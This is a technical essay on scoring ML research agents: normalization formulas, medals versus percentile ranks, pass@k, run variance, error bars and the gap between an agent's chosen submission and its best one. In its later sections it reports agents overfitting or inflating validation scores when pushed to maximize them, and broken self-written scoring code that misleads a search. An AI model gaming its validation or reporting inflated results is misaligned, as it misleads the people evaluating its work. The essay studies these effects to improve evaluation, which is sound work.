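The meaning of a score of 0.5 depends on the formula. A ratio of 0.5 is far below the baseline, while a gap closed of 0.5 means that the agent made half of the published improvement. On the log scale, 0.5 requires a slightly better result, because the agent must achieve half of the reference's reduction in the logarithm of the error. On the MLS-Bench scale and the saturating map, 0.5 means that the agent equalled the best human method or the reference. A relative gap of 0.5 requires a result 50% better than the published one, and a score of half the full range requires a gain of 50 percentage points. Neither is possible from a baseline of 0.80, but both are possible in other cases. For example, an agent that halves a published error rate has a relative gap of 0.5.

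### When the formula decides the ranking

These formulas never give a better raw result a lower score, so they can reverse the order of two agents only when a benchmark averages several tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. The first has a baseline accuracy of 0.80 and a reference accuracy of 0.90, and the second has a baseline of 0.98 and a reference of 0.99. Agent A scores 0.90 on the first task, matching the reference, and 0.98 on the second, matching the baseline. Agent B scores 0.80 on the first, matching the baseline, and 0.991 on the second, just above the reference.

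| Scale | Agent A, average | Agent B, average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to published result | 0.995 | 0.945 | A |
| Relative gap | −0.005 | −0.055 | A |
| Share of full range | 0.050 | 0.006 | A |
| Gap closed | 0.500 | 0.550 | B |
| Log scale | 0.500 | 0.576 | B |
| MLS-Bench scale | 0.250 | 0.275 | B |
| Saturating map | 0.250 | 0.268 | B |

With 1,000 test examples per task, A gets 100 more right than the baselines do, and B gets 11 more. The first three scales reflect this difference. The other four measure progress from the baseline towards the reference, so ten points on the first task count the same as one point on the second. There is some justification for this, because B reduced the errors on the second task from 20 to 9, a slightly larger proportional cut than A's reduction from 200 to 100 on the first.

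The full range is the better scale for estimating how many mistakes the agents would remove in practice, while gap closed is better for measuring how often agents can match the gains of published methods. A small gain may have taken researchers as much work as a large one.

B's lead on gap closed is fragile because it comes entirely from one extra correct answer per thousand beyond the reference. If scores were capped at 1, both agents would average 0.500. They also tie on wins, with one task each. *FML-bench* reports a count of wins next to its averages, and no rescaling of the metric can change that count.

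### How the choice of anchors moves the score

Even with a fixed formula, benchmark designers can raise or lower every agent's score by their choice of baseline. If the reference accuracy is 0.90, an agent that reaches 0.88 closes 93% of the gap from a baseline of 0.60, 80% from 0.80, and 33% from 0.87. If the baseline is an untuned method that an afternoon of tuning would have brought to 0.87, that tuning would have produced most of the agent's apparent research progress.

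A score of zero also represents very different levels of quality across benchmarks. It is the score of a trivial method in AutoResearchExam, an established method from public code in FML-bench, and the weakest of several strong human methods in MLS-Bench. A score of 0.4 in MLS-Bench can therefore represent better work than 0.6 in a benchmark with a trivial baseline.

The lower anchor in AIRS-Bench also depends on which other agents took part. If a bad run by another agent had lowered the worst accuracy in the example from 0.80 to 0.50, the agent's score would rise from 0.74 to 0.89 on the log scale, and from 0.80 to 0.95 on the linear one, although the agent did nothing differently. Foster and colleagues, who use the same formula, raised their agent's average from 0.684 to 0.729 by having a language model run small pilot experiments to choose which ideas to pursue. Both averages come from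 one study and use the same anchors, so the gain is meaningful. The average over all agents in the original AIRS-Bench study was 0.241, but comparing that with 0.684 makes sense only if the worst scores were the same in both studies.

At the upper end, a published result may be old or may never have been anyone's best effort. Lupidi and colleagues started from public leaderboards, checked each number in its paper, and replaced it when they found a better one. They say that keeping track of the best known results has become harder than ever. Their agents beat the published result on four of the 20 tasks, and on three of those the reference had an obvious handicap:

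- On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, an agent reached 0.88 against a published 0.85. The published result was from 2020, and the agent used a newer language model.
- On forecasting ride-share demand, an agent had an average error of 1.153 against 1.185. The published system was a general forecasting model that its authors had not trained on this dataset, as the agent did with its own model.
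- On judging whether one sentence follows from another, an agent reached 0.93 against a published 0.905. The published method was ordinary training of a single model, while the agent combined two models.

The agents produced better numbers, and the third is sound engineering. But beating the published result is weaker evidence here than beating a method that several groups had recently tried to improve. The reference in *NatureBench* can also be weak because some of the original methods pursued several goals at once, while the benchmark scores only one main metric. An agent that concentrates on that metric can beat the paper without achieving the paper's other goals.

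Updating the reference whenever a better result appears would keep a score of 1 close to the state of the art, but it would also change the scores of all agents tested earlier. Foster and colleagues keep the references from AIRS-Bench's release, so scores stay comparable over time, but a score of 1 gradually becomes easier to reach.

Lyu and colleagues measure their anchors themselves. They run each human method in the same restricted codebase that the agents use, which removes differences in data, software and training budget that can exist between an agent's result and a published one. They revise the task if a method falls short of its published performance. When they shrink a task to save computing time, the human methods must still rank in their published order. However, their best human method is only the best one they could reproduce, which may be weaker than the best one known.

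Scores above 1 need to be checked against the raw numbers. The GPT-5 agent's highest ResearchGym score, 1.07 on the time-series task, is the average of its ratios on two metrics, 1.27 and 0.87. The baseline's ratio on the second metric was 0.95, so the agent "surpassed" the paper overall while doing worse than the baseline on one of the two metrics. The formula also determines how much such a success can raise an average across tasks. The gap closed of 9.4 on the first metric could outweigh failures on several other tasks. Bespoke Labs' map for metrics without a fixed best value would convert 9.4 to 0.90, which limits its effect on the average but makes an extraordinary result look less than twice as good as matching the reference.

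## Medals, percentiles, averages and error bars

A normalized score compares an agent's result with one or two fixed results. A Kaggle leaderboard records hundreds or thousands of human results, so a benchmark built on Kaggle competitions can also rank the agent among people. Medals and percentiles are two common ways to report that rank, and they can put the same two agents in opposite order.

### Medals

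Kaggle gives medals to the top teams in a competition, and the thresholds depend on how many teams took part. Chan and colleagues apply the same thresholds to agents in MLE-bench:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
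| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

The grader scores the agent's file, finds where the score would fall on a saved copy of the private leaderboard, and awards the medal that a team in that place would have won. It does this for all 75 competitions, including those where Kaggle gave no medals. The benchmark's main result is the percentage of runs that win any medal. A score of 100% would be very high for a human, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

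Medals are only roughly comparable across competitions, although the thresholds are meant to make them so. Bronze requires finishing in the top 40% when there are 250 teams, but in the top 10% when there are 1,000. Gold goes to the top five of 50 teams (10%) and to the top 19 of 4,539 (0.4%).

### Percentile rank

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested a research agent of that name on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions and used percentile rank as their main measure. If a leaderboard has *N* entries and the agent is in place *R*, its percentile rank is

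P = 100(*N* − *R*)/(*N* − 1).

On the percentile scale, first place scores 100 and last place scores 0. Twelfth place among 1,315 entries, the last to earn gold, scores 99.2. An agent that moves from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard task has improved a great deal but still earns no medal. Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentiles for this reason, and because a tiny change in score near a threshold can win or lose a medal.

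Their comparison of agents after 24 hours includes a case where the two measures disagree:

| Agent | Mean percentile rank | Any medal | Silver or gold | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 | 81.5 | 72.2% | 65.6% | 41.1% |
| CobraAgent | 72.7 | 78.9% | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| FM-Agent 2.0 | 69.6 | 61.1% | 57.8% | 36.7% |

CobraAgent wins on medals and loses on everything else. About a quarter of its runs ended with a bronze, compared with 7% of AIRA2's. Its runs without a medal may also have been worse. Even if all of AIRA2's medal runs had come first, its other runs must have averaged at least the 33rd percentile to bring the overall mean to 81.5. If CobraAgent's other runs had also averaged 33, its medal runs would have averaged only about 83. So CobraAgent's medal runs placed rather low for medal winners, or its remaining runs did worse than AIRA2's, or both. (The comparison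 says little about the design of the two agents, because AIRA2 had eight GPUs and CobraAgent one.)

Counting only golds makes the result depend on very few runs. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) compared six versions of an agent on 17 MLE-bench competitions, running each version three times per competition. Of the 31 golds, 17 came from a single competition with 50 teams, and 12 competitions produced none. The basic version won six golds and a version called Fusion won three, although each won 11 medals in total. Fusion's mean percentile rank was 47.2, against 36.9 for the basic version, partly because only two of Fusion's runs failed to produce a valid submission, compared with 11 of the basic version's.

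Percentiles can exaggerate small differences in score when many human scores are close together. In a contest on converting written English to its spoken form, an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th. In another, on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, 150 of the 1,221 teams had a perfect score of 1. A submission that scores 0.99996 there is just as useful in practice, but it ranks at the 87.7th percentile and wins no medal.

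*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) keeps the human reference but returns to the raw metric. It scores an agent by the percentage it closes of the gap between a submission that does nothing and the gold threshold. An agent just short of gold on the cactus task would score almost 100. The benchmark does not cap scores at 100.

### What a human leaderboard holds fixed

MLE-bench compares every agent on a given task with the same people, whose results date from when the competition ran. An 80th percentile in its 2013 contest on bird recordings therefore means that an agent with today's tools beat 80% of the people who entered in 2013. Chan and colleagues add this caveat to their best result from 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview averaged seven gold medals across the 75 competitions, more than the five a person needs to become a Kaggle Grandmaster.

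The leaderboard doesn't equalize time or computing power either. AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 had a mean percentile rank of 71.7 after three hours, 81.5 after 24 and 83.1 after 72. With the older Gemini 3.0, its rank after 24 hours was 56.8 on one GPU and 71.8 on eight. A claim that an agent "beats 80% of humans" is therefore incomplete without the agent's running time and computing power.

METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven handcrafted research tasks, reports scores as curves over time, according to *FML-bench*. If there are curves for both people and agents, a reader can compare their scores after the same number of hours. Final leaderboard standings don't allow this because they leave out earlier scores.

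### Combining tasks into one number

Most benchmarks use the arithmetic mean. They first average the scores from the runs on each task and then average the task scores, so a task with more runs doesn't get more weight. A high score on one task can make up for a zero on another.

Uneven scores lower the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. A single zero makes the whole result zero, as in MLS-Bench, whereas the arithmetic mean of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 is still 0.68. Adding a small constant to avoid this makes the result depend on the constant. In this example, adding 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.29, and adding 0.001 gives 0.16. The geometric mean works better for ratios such as speed-ups, which are never zero. If an agent doubles the speed of one program and halves that of another, the geometric mean is 1, meaning no overall change, whereas the arithmetic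 mean is 1.25, which looks like progress.

A pairwise win rate avoids normalization. For each pair of agents, *FML-bench* counts the share of tasks where one has the strictly better raw result, then averages each agent's share over all its opponents. The AI Scientist v2 has a win rate of 58.5% and Autoresearch 57.4%, so the two are as close on this measure as on mean improvement (0.193 and 0.192). The win rate is useful confirmation because it counts every task equally, including the forgetting task that strongly affects the means.

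But win rates ignore the size of a win and depend on which other agents are included. Suppose agent X beats agent Y on six tasks out of ten. Then a weaker agent, Z, is added, which loses to Y on all ten tasks and to X only on the six where X also beats Y. The average win rate is now 60% for X and 70% for Y, so Y leads, although neither agent's results have changed. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) converts pairwise wins into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and reports these next to a score based on human rank. Elo ratings also ignore the size of each win and depend on the set of agents.

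### The best of several runs

Instead of the average run, a benchmark can report the best of *k* runs. For tasks with a pass mark, such as winning a medal, the usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* runs passes. If *c* of *n* recorded runs passed, the estimate for a task is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no passing run. If two of 16 runs win a medal, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 77%.

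Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o, the weaker model, reached 17.0% with six attempts. Comparing GPT-4o's best of six attempts with a single attempt by o1-preview would have made the two models look equal.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. An agent without the hidden labels has to choose by its validation scores and will sometimes choose wrongly. Pass@k makes more sense when one success is enough. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which gives agents open scientific problems, focuses mainly on whether the best run contains a new insight, and describes its benchmark as a "discovery probe rather than a leaderboard".

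The opposite measure is *pass^k*, the probability that all *k* runs pass. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports both measures for agents that fix software bugs. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five.

### Giving credit for speed

A final score gives no extra credit for finding a solution early, but the time-averaged score on Bespoke Labs' leaderboard does. This score, called AUARC, is the area under the curve of score over time, divided by the length of the run:

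AUARC = Σ *r*ᵢ Δ*t*ᵢ / *T*.

Here *r*ᵢ is the hidden-test score of the agent's current best submission during interval *i*, Δ*t*ᵢ is the length of that interval, and *T* is the total time. An agent that scores 0 for two hours, 0.4 for the next ten and 0.6 for the last twelve has an AUARC of (0 + 4 + 7.2)/24, or 0.47. The current best submission is the one with the highest validation score, so *r*ᵢ can go down during a run.

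The leader changes with the length of the test. GPT-6 Astra often starts with a strong solution and has the higher average score for about three hours, after which Claude Fable 5.1 overtakes it. By hour 22, Fable 5.1 also narrowly leads on AUARC, which lags behind the current score because it includes all earlier hours. For example, if Fable 5.1 had trailed by 0.10 for three hours, an average lead of 0.016 over the next 19 would have made up the deficit. GPT-6 Astra could still have led on AUARC in a 12-hour test.

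*FML-bench* computes a similar area from validation scores, but across 100 experiments rather than over hours, so long pauses to think between experiments don't reduce an agent's area. Autoresearch and AIDE have the largest areas. The AI Scientist v2 has the highest final test improvement but starts slowly. Which agent is better depends on whether the user would stop early.

### How much scores vary between runs

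The same agent can get quite different scores on the same tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents in twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They ran each combination ten times on 500 tasks, and the gap between its best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Rounding and parallel computation made runs differ even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then tried different solutions.

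Averaging several runs reduces this noise only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same team calculated that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. The problem predates language-model agents; the paper also describes a 2020 experiment that fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and got substantially different results.

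Rerunning research agents takes a lot of compute. Three 24-hour runs on each of the 75 MLE-bench competitions take 5,400 hours of GPU time, and *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* notes that published results rarely use more than three runs.

Some kinds of improvement are more repeatable than others. *Automating ML for Science* ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six problems. On a problem about images of Mars, the agent beat the baseline by 46.4%, 45.1%, 47.6% and 44.3%. Most of that gain came from using a stronger pretrained model, which the agent did every time. Gains that depended on a new insight varied more.

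When a grader retrains the agent's model from source code, the training seed adds further variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with the same data and settings but different seeds, and found that scores varied by about twice the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions. If the two errors are independent, the total error is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, times the usual error bar.

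### From test-set error to normalized error

The test set is itself a sample. An accuracy of 0.88 on 2,000 examples has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12/2,000), or 0.7 percentage points. This looks small, but gap closed divides it by the distance between the baseline and the reference:

| Baseline | Reference | Gap closed at 0.88 | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
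| 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.21 to 1.21 |

If the baseline and the reference are ten points apart, the result is clearly better than the baseline and probably below the reference. If they are only two points apart, the same accuracy on the same number of examples is consistent with both no improvement over the baseline and beating the reference. Reducing the error in the two-point case to 0.07 would take about 50,000 test examples.

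These figures treat the anchors as exact. If they have errors too, and all three errors are independent, the variance of the gap closed *g* is approximately

(σₛ² + (1 − *g*)²σ_b² + *g*²σᵣ²)/(*r* − *b*)²,

where σₛ, σ_b and σᵣ are the standard errors of the agent, baseline and reference. An error in the reference matters most when the agent is close to the reference, and an error in the baseline when it is close to the baseline. If all three are 0.7 points, the standard error in the first row rises from 0.07 to 0.09. In the second row, the approximation itself becomes unreliable because the distance between the anchors is only about twice its own standard error.

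The error on the difference between two methods is smaller if the grader runs both on the same examples, because hard examples then hurt both. Suppose the agent gets 1,760 of the 2,000 examples right and the baseline gets 1,740. On 100 examples, only one of the two is right, and in 60 of those it is the agent. The one-point difference then has a standard error of 0.5 points, compared with about 1.0 if each method had its own test set. The grader can't do this calculation from a published score without the individual predictions.

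### The same tasks or new ones

An error bar can describe how much a score would vary if the agent repeated the same tasks, or if it faced new tasks of the same kind. The second variation is usually larger. In the bug-fixing study, one agent solved 34.4% of 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. For a fresh sample of 500 tasks, the standard error of one run would be about 2.1 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the first figure to 0.5 but the second only to about 1.6, because more runs don't make the sample of tasks larger.

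*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* computes the first kind of interval. It keeps the set of tasks fixed, repeatedly draws at random from the runs on each task, recomputes the average each time, and reports the middle 95% of the results. Bespoke Labs computes the second kind by drawing tasks at random instead. An agent may be reliably better on 30 particular competitions but not at competitions in general.

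A table may also mix different kinds of error bar. Hambardzumyan and colleagues print a standard error of 4.7 points for AIRA2's medal rate and 1.1 for CobraAgent's, which makes CobraAgent look far more consistent. AIRA2's figure matches the standard error for 90 independent runs (√(0.722 × 0.278/90)). The same calculation for CobraAgent gives 4.3 points. The printed 1.1 fits the spread of three overall averages, for example if CobraAgent won medals in 23, 24 and 24 of the 30 competitions. With standard errors of 4.7 and 4.3, the 6.7-point difference in medal rate has a standard error of 6.4, so it could easily be chance. The 24.4-point difference in gold-medal rate is almost four standard errors.

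The 90 runs aren't quite independent, because three runs on the same competition tend to succeed or fail together. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, found a correlation of 0.48 between repeated trials of the same task. If AIRA2's runs were equally correlated, the standard error of 4.7 would fall to 3.4 for the same 30 competitions and rise to 6.6 for new ones.

### Comparing two agents task by task

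Tasks differ much more in difficulty than good agents differ in ability, so a comparison should first remove the effect of difficulty. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) averages each agent's runs on each task and subtracts one agent's average from the other's. It then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error.

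Suppose agent A scores 0.90, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.70 on four tasks, and agent B scores 0.80, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.65. A leads by 0.075 on average. The standard error of that lead is 0.18 if the two sets of scores are treated as independent, because both agents' scores vary so much between tasks. Pairing the scores by task and using the differences reduces it to 0.014, because A leads by either 0.05 or 0.10 on every task.

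Pairing helps less in real data, but it still helps considerably. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of 84 programming tasks in a game engine, calculates the smallest true difference between two models that it would detect four times out of five. For a typical pair of models, this is 9.2 percentage points with pairing and 18.3 without. An unpaired comparison would need about four times as many tasks to detect differences as small as the paired one can.

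Even in a paired comparison, whether a difference is significant can depend on the measure. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* compared Malena, a single long session of a coding agent, with a tree search called UCB1 on 29 competitions. Malena's medal rate was significantly higher, by 6.6 points (95% interval 0.4 to 12.9). Its percentile rank was 2.4 points higher, but this difference was not significant because the interval, −1.1 to 5.9, includes zero. Malena had the higher medal rate on seven competitions and UCB1 on three, and they tied on 19.

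Those intervals hold the 29 competitions fixed. A simple sign test instead treats the ten competitions without a tie as a sample from a larger population. By that test, if neither agent were better, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time. The medal result is therefore reasonable evidence that Malena does better on these competitions, but weak evidence that it would do better on others.

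## Why an agent's chosen submission scores below its best one

Malena and UCB1 each produce many candidate solutions in 24 hours, but only one candidate from each run gets the official score. The agent or its harness picks it without the hidden labels, usually by taking the candidate with the highest validation score. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* calls this *self-selection*. Under *oracle selection*, the researchers grade every candidate and take the one with the highest hidden-test score. The *selection gap* is the difference between the hidden-test scores of the self-selected and oracle-selected candidates. If the agent's choice lands at the 64th percentile and its best candidate would have landed at the 71st, the gap is seven percentile points.

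An agent's chosen submission scores below its best one partly because the agent passed over better work it had already produced, and partly because some submissions score higher by luck, which no agent could have used to choose between them.

### How luck picks the winner

Suppose an agent has 50 candidates, all with a true accuracy of 0.85, and checks each one on a separate random sample of 1,000 labelled examples. A single validation score then has a typical error of √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000), or 1.13 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.25 on average, so the best validation score will be about 2.25 × 1.13 = 2.5 points too high. The agent sees 0.875, and the hidden test gives about 0.85. In general,

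optimism ≈ *m*ₙ √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*),

where *p* is the true accuracy, *k* the number of validation examples and *m*ₙ the average highest value among *n* standard normal draws. *m*ₙ grows slowly, from 1.54 for 10 candidates to 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. Going from 50 candidates to 500 adds 0.9 points of optimism in this example, while using four times as many validation examples halves it.

The agent lost no accuracy here, because all the candidates were equally good. Now suppose their true accuracies vary too, with a standard deviation of 1.13 points. The best of the 50 is then about 2.5 points above average. The candidate with the highest validation score is 3.6 points above average on validation, but half of that lead is luck, so its true accuracy is only 1.8 points above average. By choosing it, the agent gives up 0.7 points of accuracy and overestimates its choice by 1.8 points.

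The oracle doesn't reliably find the best candidate either, because it relies on a finite test set. If the validation and test sets are equally large and come from the same source, and the agent fixed its candidates before looking at either, then the agent and the oracle select by equally noisy scores, and the oracle's choice is on average no better than the agent's. The oracle's choice has the higher test score only because the oracle selected it by that score.

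### What changes when candidates share validation data

Agents often check their candidates on the same examples. An unusually hard set then lowers every candidate's score without affecting which one is chosen. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ, the average optimism is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the 2.5 points become 1.3. Two candidates with an accuracy of 0.85 have that correlation if exactly one of them is right on 6.4% of the examples. If their errors were independent, this would happen on 25.5% of the examples.

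This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't use the scores to design new candidates. If it does, it can keep a change that helps only on these 1,000 examples and build the next change on it, so gains from luck can add up over a long search.

Sharing also removes a different problem, which is that an agent that writes new validation code for each candidate may get scores that aren't comparable. Suppose candidate A has a true accuracy of 0.86 and a validation score of 0.86. Candidate B has a true accuracy of 0.84, but its code puts near-duplicates of the training pictures in the validation set, so its validation score is 0.90. The agent picks B. The more candidates an agent writes this way, the more likely one of them has such a flaw, and the agent tends to pick the flawed one.

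### Medals lost to selection

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured the loss on MLE-bench Lite, a 22-competition subset of MLE-bench. Their agents had 24 hours and one H200 GPU, and searched for solutions by always improving the current best, growing a search tree, or evolving a population of programs. Oracle selection, which picks the solution with the best test score, would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. By comparison, all of their improvements to the agent's design together raised the best medal rate on this subset from 39.6% to 47.7%.

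The loss of 9 to 13 points, which Toledo and colleagues call "systematic overfitting", is an upper limit on what better selection could have recovered, because oracle selection also benefits from luck. It earns a medal whenever any candidate in the search reaches the threshold. Suppose the 50 equally good candidates from the earlier example need 0.87 on a hidden test set of 1,000 examples to earn a medal. The agent's choice reaches that about 4% of the time. If the candidates' test errors have a correlation of 0.75, at least one of the 50 reaches it about a quarter of the time. Oracle selection would then add about 20 points to the medal rate, even though the agent had nothing better to submit.

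The setup Toledo and colleagues used could also produce scores that weren't comparable between candidates. In the AIDE design they started from, a candidate's score comes from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts, trains five times with a different part held out each time, and averages the results. The step that writes or modifies a candidate also defines how to evaluate it, so the scoring function is, in their words, "not global".

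### Taking evaluation away from the agent

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, built AIRA2 partly to close this gap. Its *Hidden Consistent Evaluation* protocol makes three changes:

- It fixes the data split before the search begins. The agent trains on 80% of the labelled examples, a further 10% (the search set) guides the search, and the last 10% (the selection set) decides the final choice. Every candidate and every run uses the same split.
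- It hides the labels of the search and selection sets. The harness evaluates each candidate in a separate container and gives the agent only the score on the search set.
- It separates the search from the final choice. Scores on the selection set have no influence on which candidates the agent develops further.

The agent loses a fifth of its training data under this protocol, because AIRA2 does not retrain its final model on all the labels. Someone also has to prepare the splits for each task.

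To measure the benefit, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 with Gemini 3.0 on 30 competitions, once with the protocol and once with agents that split the data and reported their scores themselves:

| Result | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank with the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Percentile rank without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |
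| Medal rate with the protocol | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Medal rate without it | 29.7% | 46.5% | 47.5% |

The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains in percentile rank, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, but uneven numbers of runs may have caused it. The medal rates without the protocol fit 101 runs (46.5% is 47 of 101), whereas three runs on each of 30 competitions would make 90. If some competitions had extra runs, averaging over runs would give a different result from averaging over competitions.

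The gain is large on either version. Taking the standard errors in the table at face value, the differences at 24 and 72 hours are 2.7 and 3.6 times their standard errors. These differences also reflect changes in the search itself, because the agent develops different candidates when a better score shows it which ones work, so they are not selection gaps. With the protocol, the selection gap was about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

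### Inconsistent evaluation or memorized data

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that inconsistent evaluation explains why agents in earlier studies got worse when they searched for too long. Those studies had attributed the decline to overfitting. If AIRA2 had been overfitting to its search set, submissions chosen by their score on that set should have done worse on the test set as the search went on. Instead, their test results kept improving for 72 hours. Choosing by score on a separate selection set, which the search had never used, made little difference.

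They also describe a bug that shows how a bad evaluation can ruin a long search. In a competition on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, an agent's code stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to use numbers. The function then returned an error of exactly zero for any predictions. A search that relies on this score will keep this candidate as its best, however good the later ones are.

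The timing in the table gives their explanation some further support. Overfitting through repeated use of the same examples should get worse as the search goes on, but the protocol had already added 16.5 points after three hours, most of its eventual benefit. This isn't decisive, because AIRA2 can evaluate many candidates in three hours with eight GPUs. The gold-medal rates at 24 hours were also close, at 32.2% with the protocol and 30.7% without it. This suggests that leaving out the protocol mostly hurt runs that did badly, as one would expect if a few runs chose broken candidates.

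The evidence for an actual decline is weaker. Hambardzumyan and colleagues plot a curve that peaks early and then falls, but in the table, scores without the protocol barely changed between 24 and 72 hours. The mean percentile rank fell by only half a point, with standard errors above four points, and the medal rate rose by one point.

A bigger problem is that the protocol fixed the split and took the labels and scoring code away from the agent, all at once. Comparing the two sets shows that separating the final choice from the search mattered little, but the experiment doesn't distinguish lucky splits from bugs, unreadable score reports or deliberately inflated scores. AIRA2 also had little opportunity to memorize the search labels because it never saw them. The agents in the earlier studies had the labels, since they computed their own validation scores.

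Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested how much this access matters. They gave Claude agents eight tasks, ranging from census data to language modelling, and at first let them see only the validation score of each model they trained. A second agent then condensed the winning approach into a very short prompt. A third agent tried to rebuild the result from that prompt and the training data, without the validation set or any of the first agent's code.

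Prompts of 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, were largely enough. On the language-modelling task, the first agent had made about 30 non-default choices, and 16 tokens were enough to match its result on new data. A prompt that short can name an architecture and an optimizer but has little room for the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so most of the gains must have come from methods that work in general. Agents told only whether each model beat the previous best also did at least as well as agents shown the full score.

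The results changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. Of 102 checkpoints where an agent set a new best score, 38 scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on data the agent had never seen. These gaps disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the models from short prompts.

So agents can overfit severely when they have the labels and are strongly pushed to use them, but they overfit much less when they see only scores. This supports Hambardzumyan and colleagues' conclusion about AIRA2 itself. For the older agents, inconsistent evaluation is the more likely main cause, since nobody had told them to maximize validation scores by any means, but the experiments don't rule out some memorization. The result for score-only feedback may also depend on the size of the validation sets, which held at least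 5,000 examples. A validation set made from a tenth of the labels in a small Kaggle competition can be far smaller, and luck then affects the scores more.

### Independent attempts and one long session

The October 2026 study *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* measured selection gaps for five ways of using the same model, GLM 5.2, for 24 hours on 29 competitions. Apart from Malena's single session, they all consist of shorter attempts that each produce one submission. The scores are mean percentile ranks:

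| Strategy | Chosen submission | Oracle's choice | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena, one long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| Always refine the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) |
| Always refine the best-validated solution | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| UCB1, tree search | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) |
| Independent attempts from scratch | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) |

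The long session and the independent attempts have almost the same oracle score, so nearly all of the five-point difference between their official results comes from the choice of final submission.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* suggests that the harness can choose a weaker submission because each independent attempt has its own validation split, so the scores it ranks aren't comparable. Within one session, an agent tends to reuse its validation code, which keeps its scores on the same scale. If this is right, the gap between the chosen and best submissions should grow with the number of different validation methods, not simply with the number of submissions, but the study didn't test that prediction.

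It did try three remedies for independent attempts, with a total of 12 hours per competition:

| Remedy | Chosen submission | Oracle's choice | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 (3.7 to 7.4) |
| Strict validation instructions | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 (0.9 to 7.3) |
| Fixed split with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 (2.4 to 5.9) |
| Shared starting solution | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 (1.1 to 2.9) |

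In the last row, a first attempt builds a simple solution with a careful validation split, and all later attempts start from it. This remedy reduced the selection gap the most, but only by lowering the oracle's score. The agent's chosen submission scored no better than it did without a remedy. An agent can have a small selection gap just because its candidates are all alike, so the gap is informative only alongside the chosen submission's score.

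The third row fits less well with the idea that comparable scores are what matters. A fixed split with hidden labels puts every attempt on the same scale, much as AIRA2's protocol does, yet the gap fell only from 5.4 to 4.5 and the official result didn't improve. The intervals are wide enough to allow a much larger effect. The two cases may also differ because AIRA2 uses each score to decide what to develop next, so a false score can mislead the rest of the search, while among independent attempts it can only make the final choice wrong. The fixed split also left less data for training.

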